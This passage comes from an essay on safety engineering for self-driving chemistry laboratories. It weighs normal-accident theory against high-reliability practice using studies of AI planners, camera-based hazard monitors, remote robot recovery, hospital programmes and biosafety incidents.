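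The guarantee holds only if some available command satisfies the rule. If the reaction gives off 7 watts at 80 °C, the heater would have to supply minus 1 watt, which is impossible because a heater cannot cool. The software also needs the correct temperature and the correct value of q, which nobody knows for a new mixture. If the probe has slipped out of the block and reads 25 °C, the formula permits 28 watts, so the software allows the heater the full 20.

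*Safe-SDL* describes its layers as independent, so that a single failure must get past several of them to cause harm. In this example, however, the ordinary heater controller and the barrier function use the same probe, so one fault defeats both. *Safe-SDL* does recommend that different kinds of sensor agree before a critical step, which would help if designers did this at every block.

Safeguards in a self-driving laboratory can also create new interactions. Adding catalyst slowly, over 30 minutes, keeps a pump and a vessel busy, so other samples must wait. If the stirrer stops during the addition, catalyst can collect in one place and act all at once when stirring resumes. Aborting an operation is also difficult. *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of rollback from databases, where software can undo a half-finished change, but Yang and colleagues point out that many laboratory steps, such as mixing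 two chemicals, are irreversible.

*Safe-SDL* has no experiments of its own and leaves deployment results to later versions. Simulating first has had a modest test elsewhere. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs each block of instructions on a virtual copy of the laboratory. When a planner tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the simulation rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The planner switched to seven tips.

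The simulation did not predict a subtler fault. The robot was diluting dye in steps that should each have halved the concentration, but pipette tips working at the bottom of the wells left dense dye there and carried about 70 percent of it forward. The planner detected that the measurements were wrong but attributed the error to poor mixing. A person found the full cause in side-view video, which showed that some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well. These tests show that simulation catches mistakes its designers modelled, but they give no information about chemical hazards because Delley and colleagues used only dye and water.

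### Chemist Eye and robots that move on a warning

*Safe-SDL* mostly blocks or reduces commands, while *Chemist Eye*, the Liverpool monitoring system, can also issue them. It uses cameras to check for people without lab coats, people who have collapsed, and hot spots that may be fires. A vision-language model then suggests where three mobile robots should go to keep clear.

The system's developers report scores of 88 percent for spotting hazards and 95 percent for decisions. They tested it on recordings from their own laboratory because starting fires or asking people to collapse near moving robots would have been unsafe.

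Some of the images were deliberately difficult, with several people or partly hidden bodies. On these, one vision-language model recognized 97 percent of the people on the floor but also labelled 17 percent of the others as fallen. At that rate, a system that checked one upright person every minute would raise about ten false alarms an hour, though ordinary laboratory scenes should be easier than the test. YOLO, a conventional image detector, wrongly flagged only about 2 percent, but it missed more than a third of the people on the floor.

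The best models scored the 95 percent for decisions after other software had drawn safety perimeters and removed every unsafe position from the list of choices. Without any list, the models succeeded in only two to six of every ten trials and sometimes sent robots close to the fire or the injured person. Most of the safety evidently came from the simple geometry. The number of trials was also small, and a score of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75 percent to nearly 100.

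A false alarm from Chemist Eye could cause an accident. Its infrared cameras flag any monitored spot above a set temperature as a possible fire, and the developers used 55 °C in their tests. Suppose a planner later chooses 80 °C for a sealed vial and nobody has raised the threshold. The normal experiment would trigger a fire alarm, and Chemist Eye would send the robots away, including the one due to take the vial off the heat. The vial might then burst, although no component had failed. Nobody has reported such an accident, but it is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

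False reports of missing lab coats could cause similar trouble, because the system freezes the mobile robots when it detects a missing coat. In the difficult images, the models wrongly reported a missing coat for about one in ten people who were wearing one. A robot frozen by mistake might be holding a reactive sample or blocking a doorway. The cameras and robots also communicate through one Wi-Fi router, so a network failure could disable both the warning and the means of moving the robots.

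The developers write that these models are not yet trustworthy for autonomous safety decisions and that Chemist Eye is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system. They see more promise in alerting people, and they suggest fixed safe areas for the robots. That seems right. Designers could also limit automatic safeguards to actions that do no harm even in a false alarm, much as the Navy let its lowest-ranking sailors halt a landing but not order one.

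### Removing the hazard instead

Leveson and colleagues rate redundancy and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to eliminate the hazard or make it much less likely, for example by replacing a dangerous material or separating parts that don't need to be connected. In a self-driving laboratory, incompatible fittings on the bleach and acid lines would keep a student or the planning software from connecting them by mistake.

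Quantity and concentration are useful controls because they work even when every sensor is wrong. If a mixture decomposes and releases one millimole of gas into 10 millilitres of empty space in a sealed vial, the pressure rises by about 2.5 bar at room temperature. A tenth of the material raises it by a quarter of a bar. For heat, the worst case is that none escapes, and then the temperature rises by

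ΔT = cH/s

where c is the concentration, H is the heat released per mole, and s is the heat needed to warm a litre by one degree. Take a reaction in water that releases 100 kilojoules per mole and starts at 60 °C. At 1 mole per litre, it can warm by only about 24 degrees, to 84 °C. At 5 moles per litre, it could warm by 119 degrees, far past the boiling point. Volume does not appear in the formula, so a smaller vial helps with heat only because it cools faster.

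These measures have drawbacks too, though most are easier to foresee than the interactions of a monitoring system.

| Measure | Protection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller quantities | Less gas, less heat and less to spill | Weighing errors matter more, and running ten times as many vials puts the same total in the waste bottle |
| More dilute mixtures | A ceiling on self-heating | Reactions run more slowly, and a flammable solvent adds fuel |
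| Safer reagents | Replacing a flammable solvent with water removes the solvent fire | The reaction may not work in water |
| A heater too weak to pass the limit | Holds whatever the probe reads, if the reaction adds little heat | Each experiment takes longer to warm up |
| A disk that bursts at a set pressure | Needs no power or software | It releases vapour, so the vessel must vent somewhere safe |
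| A safe state for every step | Anyone, or any program, can stop the run | Designers may have to rule out some reactions or add cooling that works without power |

*Safe-SDL* recommends several safeguards, including burst disks, relief valves and limits on the total energy available. It concludes that people cannot react in time to heating methods that pass 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, and that the protection has to come from the design.

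Nobody appears to have compared accident rates in self-driving laboratories with and without these safeguards. The tests measured whether software spotted a hazard or produced a correct plan, so they cannot settle the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. They support Perrow's warning that safeguards introduce faults, since AutoLabs added unneeded water and one version got worse with more information. They also support the view that checks help, since Google's simulation stopped an impossible movement and AutoLabs produced better protocols with an expert reviewer.

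The consequences of a false alarm are a reasonable guide to where extra checks belong. If a second balance disagrees with the first, the laboratory repeats a measurement and loses a few minutes. Removing hazards would not catch this error, because a drifting balance corrupts the data even when the powder is harmless. An alarm that interrupts a hot reaction can create a new danger, so in that case it is better to weaken the heater or dilute the mixture before adding software checks.

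Some laboratories cannot remove a hazard because their research requires it. A team developing battery electrolytes may need flammable solvents, and a team studying a virus needs the virus. The battery team can work with a few drops at a time and keep the bulk supply in another room. Small quantities help the virus team much less, so it has to rely more on containment and on checks that do not share a sensor, database or language model with one another.

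## Can a laboratory that learns by trial and error be a high-reliability organization?

Containment and independent checks last only as long as people maintain them, and high-reliability theory is largely an account of how people do that. But La Porte and Consolini described high-reliability organizations as ones that cannot learn by trial and error, because the errors would do too much harm. Taken literally, this description excludes self-driving laboratories, which exist to learn by trial and error.

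### Trials inside fixed limits

A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that a recipe can fail without the laboratory's operation failing. The planner may try thousands of recipes, as long as neither the software nor the staff experiment with how much pressure a vial can hold. *Safe-SDL* expresses this idea in engineering terms as an operational design domain.

*La Agente Óptima* reports that an agent based on a language model raised the yield of a reaction from 30 to 59 percent over 23 experiments in a five-day campaign on a flow-chemistry platform. A separate program on the robot's own computer limited what the agent could do. The program allowed only one campaign at a time, rejected any request that did not match the robot's recorded state or current capabilities, and would not start until a technician logged in on site certified the vials' positions. The agent could make mistakes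 about the chemistry, but it could not rely on its own guess about where the vials were. Delley and colleagues describe similar limits in the Google system, including maximum shaking speeds, the capacity of each container and a table of reagents that must not be mixed.

This works well for the equipment, because engineers can measure a container or an arm before a campaign starts. It works less well for the chemistry, because a table of incompatible reagents lists only known combinations, and a laboratory that searches for new materials spends much of its time on untested ones. Suppose that one untested mixture in 10,000 decomposes violently and is missing from every table. A chemist who runs three new mixtures a day for 250 days has about a 7 percent chance of meeting one in a year. A platform that runs 48 every night has about an 83 percent chance. If the platform's limits happened to exclude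 nine out of ten such mixtures, the chance would still be about 16 percent.

A better version of the reply sets limits that make errors tolerable, without trying to prevent them all. If each vial holds so little that it can burst behind a shield without hurting anyone or breaking anything expensive, the laboratory can learn by trial and error even which mixtures explode. Carrier crews never had this option because they could not scale down the jets they practised with.

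Each limit also applies to only one arrangement of equipment, and laboratories often rearrange theirs. Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022) found in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* that only about 70 percent of the academic laboratories they surveyed used a standard safety review for new experimental setups or changes to existing ones. A team that moves an instrument without a review is running a trial on the equipment itself, the kind of trial La Porte and Consolini had in mind.

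Their exclusion therefore seems too strict for a laboratory that uses tiny quantities and reviews every change to its equipment, but right for one that grows pathogens or scales up new reactions overnight. Even a laboratory to which the exclusion doesn't apply would have to carry out the five processes that Weick and his co-authors identified, relying mostly on people who are off-site.

### Preoccupation with failure

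In a closed-loop laboratory, preoccupation with failure would mean that staff investigate a retried movement or a dropped connection even when the run finished normally. Automated equipment gives them useful records for this. For example, the optimizer in *La Agente Óptima* keeps a searchable record of every action in a campaign and of how the software arrived at each suggestion.

But someone has to read the record, and software that restarts the platform automatically removes the interruption that would prompt them to look. A laboratory could counter this by reviewing the number of automatic restarts every week and treating a rise as a fault.

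Ordinary laboratories do not have a strong habit of this kind to build on. Ezenwa and colleagues sent a survey to about 150 heads of laboratories and received 31 responses. About 85 percent of respondents regularly discussed safety in group meetings and about 90 percent had written procedures for hazardous work, but only about half knew of a database of safety incidents in their department. People who care about safety were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

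### Reluctance to simplify

Language-model planners are particularly weak here because they can settle on an explanation before the experiments start. *La Agente Óptima* cites a test in which Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled an agent's measured results. The agent performed about as well, so it was evidently choosing experiments based on its training and hardly using the measurements. Combining the model's prior knowledge with a separate acquisition step restored the lost performance.

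*La Agente Óptima* also describes a catalyst campaign that shows what people contribute. The language model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that triggered no alarm and that only human inspection caught. A team of experts, also limited to 160 experiments, tried more varied formulations and found a catalyst that was more active on average. The experts spent 34.7 hours thinking, or about 13 minutes per experiment, while the language model spent about an hour, or 22 seconds per experiment. People notice odd results during some of those 13 minutes, which managers usually count as time to be saved.

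Agents sometimes question their readings. In a campaign to control how far droplets spread on a surface, the agent in *La Agente Óptima* found and corrected a measurement failure partway through. The campaign ended just short of its target, and the agent concluded that the available liquids could probably not reach it. Its developers judged this conclusion correct. This is one success that the developers chose to report, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would miss such a fault.

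A laboratory could make the habit explicit by requiring the planner to record two explanations for any surprising result, and an experiment that would distinguish them, before it runs any hot experiment. The planner might meet this requirement with a weak second explanation, so a chemist would have to check some of the explanations.

### Sensitivity to operations

Trevan (2015), in *Biological research*, describes an animal disease laboratory in Afghanistan that exactly followed procedures copied from Western laboratories. Staff bagged biological waste for incineration as instructed, but the laboratory had no budget for fuel, so the bags piled up beside the incinerator and the waste stayed dangerous. A scheduler that marks a task as done when it sends the command can fail in the same way.

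Builders of self-driving laboratories have replaced part of a bench worker's awareness with explicit checks. The liquid-testing platform in *La Agente Óptima* uses a communication channel that cannot label which reply belongs to which request, so its software runs one experiment at a time and accepts a measurement only if the reported formulation matches the one it sent. A person working with two beakers would rarely need such a rule. Delley and colleagues align each run's code with video and a history of what every well contained, so a reviewer can see what happened at any moment.

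Those reconstructions are useful the next morning, but sailors on a carrier used their shared picture to act in time. Cameras also miss smells and often sounds. The cheapest remedy is probably to have someone walk round the platform before and after each unattended run, only to look, listen and smell, though this doesn't help during the run.

### Commitment to resilience, and recovery by remote control

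Resilience requires people who can contain a fault. In a self-driving laboratory at night, this often means someone taking over the robot arm from home. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Nottingham, tested how well people do this with a 3D mouse, a knob that the operator pushes, pulls and twists to steer the arm while watching video from a camera on its wrist.

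In the three staged faults, the operator had to finish an interrupted transfer of a glass vial, find a missing vial holder and put it in place, or pick up a dropped vial at an angle and deliver it to its holder.

Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts, half in each of two control modes. In the coupled mode, the knob controlled all six of the arm's motions, three directions and three rotations. In the decoupled mode, the knob controlled four motions, and separate keys controlled the two that tilt the gripper. An attempt failed if the arm collided with something, pushed too hard, overreached or left its workspace.

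| Measure | Coupled mode | Decoupled mode |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the interrupted transfer | 71 percent | 86 percent |
| Gain with the missing holder | | 6 points |
| Gain with the dropped vial | | 22 points |
| Overall success | 70.5 percent | 80.4 percent |
| Time to finish | | 25.6 seconds shorter on average |

The time saving is the firmest result, with a 95 percent interval from about 14 to 37 seconds. The gain in success is much less certain, because with roughly 43 attempts in each mode, a gap of ten points could easily arise by chance. The overall gain is also smaller than the gains on the three tasks would suggest, perhaps because of how Wu and colleagues averaged across participants.

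A laboratory manager should probably pay more attention to the failures. Even in the better mode, about one attempt in five failed, and in a real laboratory a failed recovery could break a second vial. Repeating an attempt is harmless with an empty vial, but much less so with one that holds something hot or toxic.

A second study tested practice and guidance. Six men and two women steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers, twelve times each. Fewer than half succeeded in the first two rounds, mostly because they overextended the arm or moved it into positions where they could not control it properly. By the sixth round, everyone succeeded. Wu and colleagues then demonstrated two routes for the participants to copy, a direct one and a longer one in simple stages. Some participants failed again at first, but two attempts later 85 percent succeeded with the direct route and all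 of them with the staged route. Average times fell from 77 seconds without guidance to 43 seconds with the direct route and 39 with the staged one. The guided attempts always came after the unguided ones, so some of the improvement came from practice.

In a final demonstration, an operator cleaned up a simulated chemical spill, threw away sharp waste and wiped a whiteboard without entering the workspace. Wu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a measured test. They acknowledge that they had few participants, mostly novices, and that the staged faults were simpler than real ones. They analysed the risk of collisions only afterwards, from recordings. Their system does not diagnose faults, so an operator woken at night would have to work out what had gone wrong before moving anything.

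The learning curve matters most for staffing. Suppose a laboratory needs a remote takeover once a month and six people share the duty. Each person would take over twice a year, so it would take three years to reach the six attempts that participants needed to become dependable. They would probably forget a good deal between attempts, although the study did not test this. An afternoon of rehearsal on an idle arm would solve most of the problem, but the laboratory would need an idle arm and a manager who accepts the lost output.

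### Deference to expertise

The vial check on the Amsterdam platform is a small example of deference to expertise, since a technician can hold up a campaign even when a professor wants to start it and the software is ready. But the check covers only the start of the campaign. A laboratory that deferred to expertise as much as an aircraft carrier does would also let the technician stop a run, from home if necessary.

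Deferring to expertise also requires experts, and automation reduces the routine work that trains them. A student who has only supervised a robot may never learn how a reaction looks just before it boils over. Gillum (2023), in *Making of a Biosafety Officer*, argues that people who keep biological laboratories safe gain their skill mainly on the job and that much of it is hard to write down. An estimated 54 percent of them are over 50, and one survey suggests that biosafety officers over 70 outnumber those under 30 by six to one.

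Delley and colleagues propose to record such knowledge by feeding experts' corrections of each run back into the software's training data. This should preserve what an expert can express about a recorded run, but much less of what the expert would have noticed in the room. Ships' crews had a similar problem when the Navy tried to put a carrier's operations into a computer system.

Turnover makes this worse in universities. Aircraft carriers coped with high turnover through constant training and long-serving petty officers. The student who builds a laboratory's platform often leaves soon after it begins to work, and may be the only person who knows, for example, why the script waits eleven seconds before opening a valve. The next student may delete the delay because it seems unnecessary.

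### What happened when hospitals tried

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether an organization can adopt these practices deliberately. *High-Reliability Health Care* (Chassin and Loeb, 2013) concluded that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout, and offered a framework for moving towards it. *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes* (Clay-Williams, Nosrati and colleagues, 2014) described the evidence for hospital-wide safety programmes as sparse.

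The evidence has since grown only a little. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched 3,305 records and found eleven suitable studies, four of which measured serious harm in ways that help to answer the question.

| Study | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lyren and colleagues, 2017 | 32 children's hospitals, followed for three years | Serious safety events fell 32 percent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days |
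| Randall and colleagues, 2021 | 25 children's hospitals, compared at one time | No clear link between overall high-reliability score and harm |
| Sculli and colleagues, 2022 | One veterans' hospital, before and after | Near misses that could have been serious fell by more than half; serious events did not change |
| Sawyer and colleagues, 2025 | 18 veterans' facilities that adopted the programme early, compared with 121 others | More reporting and better safety culture; no difference in serious events |

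The comparison of veterans' facilities has the strongest design because it had a control group, and its results on serious harm are the least encouraging. Less serious harmful events rose slightly in the facilities with the programme and fell in the others. Morales and colleagues think better reporting may explain the rise, which is plausible, but almost any bad result could be explained the same way. They also count the single veterans' hospital as a success on serious events, although they report a fall only in its near misses.

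Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, found that hospitals with a better culture of safety had less harm. This could be a chance result, because they tested several components of their score and analyzed only 25 of the 95 hospitals they invited.

Programmes designed to protect patients may also do little for staff, who are most at risk in a laboratory. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) compared 124 veterans' facilities. Staff at those that had run the programme longest rated it as slightly better established (3.83 compared with 3.75 on a five-point scale), but they suffered no fewer injuries from lifting and moving patients. Facilities with more staff per patient had fewer injuries, though this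 link disappeared once the analysis allowed for the facility's size and complexity. Spare staff are a form of slack, so the result slightly favours Perrow's view.

These effects are hard to measure because serious accidents are rare. At 0.77 serious events per 10,000 patient days, a hospital with 100 occupied beds would have about three a year, and at 0.52 it would have about two. A single hospital could not distinguish that improvement from chance, and neither could a single laboratory, which would have far fewer serious accidents.

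Martelli, Rivard and Roberts (2018) warn in *Caveats for high reliability in healthcare* that integrated health systems will probably work very differently from the organizations the Berkeley group studied, and that managers must first decide where the system ends and how reliable it needs to be. A self-driving laboratory that shares device drivers and planning software with other sites has the same difficulty. But it has the advantage that it can refuse a dangerous sample, whereas an emergency department cannot turn away a dangerous illness.

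### Biological laboratories

Trevan urged biologists to adopt high-reliability practices after a series of anthrax accidents. In 2014, staff at a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory sent out samples they wrongly believed were sterile, potentially exposing 41 people. In 2015, an investigation found that an Army facility had been sterilizing anthrax improperly for several years and might have sent live spores to 52 laboratories in four countries.

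Both institutions had procedures, training and money. Trevan blames the lack of a safety culture, and says most laboratories that handle dangerous organisms are "stuck in compliance mode", following rules that outsiders wrote and leaving safety to a specialist officer. He also says most basic-research laboratories reward publication over safety, and that their managers can do little about tenured professors who ignore the rules.

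Work with new gene-editing tools often has no standard procedure. Trevan thinks high-reliability practice is especially valuable there because staff keep comparing what happens with what they expected and adjust their safety plans as they learn. La Porte and Consolini would have thought an organization in that position badly placed to be reliable. Trevan argues persuasively that such a laboratory needs these habits, but that doesn't show they are enough to make it reliable.

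Trevan cites Alcoa, a metals company, as evidence that a culture can change. Alcoa began a safety drive in the late 1980s and cut lost workdays from 1.86 to 0.18 per 100 years of work over a decade. Trevan proposed that the CDC test the approach in one of its units before extending it, but no published evaluation of such a test appears to exist. Accident records were also scattered until recently. Chatham House (2023) describes the first review of all publicly available reports of laboratory accidents with biological agents, covering 2000 to 2021.

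### Guidance from the Department of Energy

The United States Department of Energy, which funds the national laboratories behind A-Lab, AutoLabs and the Livermore study, has paid attention to this research for more than twenty years. In *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, Matthews (2004) applied academic work on hazardous organizations, including Perrow's theory and the Berkeley group's, to the department's nuclear weapons sites. He wrote for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, and warned that management changes meant to raise productivity could make a rare but severe accident more likely. Matthews (2005) complained that the literature offered plenty of theory but little solid advice for nuclear work.

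The department's contractors tried to supply the advice. B&W Pantex, the company that ran the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, produced *High reliability operations* (2008). Its subtitle calls it a practical guide to avoiding "the system accident", so it applies the Berkeley group's ideas to the kind of accident Perrow described. A Department of Energy handbook on accident investigation (2012) encourages analysts to study near misses and draws on high-reliability research. EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, traces parts of the department's safety management manual to the same research. Staff from Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Argonne served on one of EFCOG's teams on human performance.

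Most of this advice comes from nuclear operations, where staff repeat known procedures and managers can demand that nobody improvise. No published guidance appears to adapt it to a platform whose procedures change every twenty minutes. The advice on reporting near misses would transfer easily, but the advice on following procedure would need rewriting, because in a closed loop the planner, or the person who set its limits, writes the procedure.

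### University, national laboratory and company

The Berkeley researchers thought the organizations they studied depended on ample money, clear goals and close outside scrutiny. The table compares three kinds of institution on these conditions. Entries without a source are inferred from how such institutions usually work.

| Condition | University group | National laboratory | Commercial facility |
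|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants expire, and technicians' jobs often end with them | Steadier, though Matthews warned about changes meant to raise productivity | Depends on customers, and idle equipment earns nothing |
| Shared goal | Papers and degrees, which Trevan says laboratories reward ahead of safety | Science and safe operation, which can conflict | A service that works, for as many customers as possible |
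| Outside scrutiny | Light: about half the academics whom Ezenwa and colleagues surveyed knew of an incident database | Strongest, especially at nuclear sites | Regulators and customers, but companies have reason to keep near misses private |

National laboratories come closest to the researchers' conditions on paper, but scrutiny of them is uneven. The nuclear safety board oversees defence nuclear facilities, so it would not normally oversee a robot that mixes battery powders in another building.

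The evidence on behaviour gives a different ranking. Schröder and colleagues compared academic, government and industrial researchers and concluded, according to APLU, an association of American public universities, that industry had the best-functioning safety culture and universities the least established. They based this on whether researchers wore protective equipment and assessed risks, since researchers in all three settings saw the dangers in much the same way. Ezenwa and colleagues add that, in the same study, research seemed to take precedence over safety in many university and government laboratories. The study did not cover robots, and a company whose staff reliably wear protective equipment may still keep every cart busy all night.

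These comparisons leave out one advantage of universities, which is that a group can usually stop for a week with little harm beyond a delayed paper, whereas a commercial facility that stops for a day disappoints its customers. Whether students feel able to stop depends mostly on their supervisor. Scrutiny is the easiest of the missing conditions to supply, because two neighbouring groups could inspect each other's platforms and read each other's restart logs every month. APLU recommends partnerships through which academics can learn from industrial and government laboratories, and visitors from those laboratories would be more likely than the group's own students to ask why a script waits eleven seconds.
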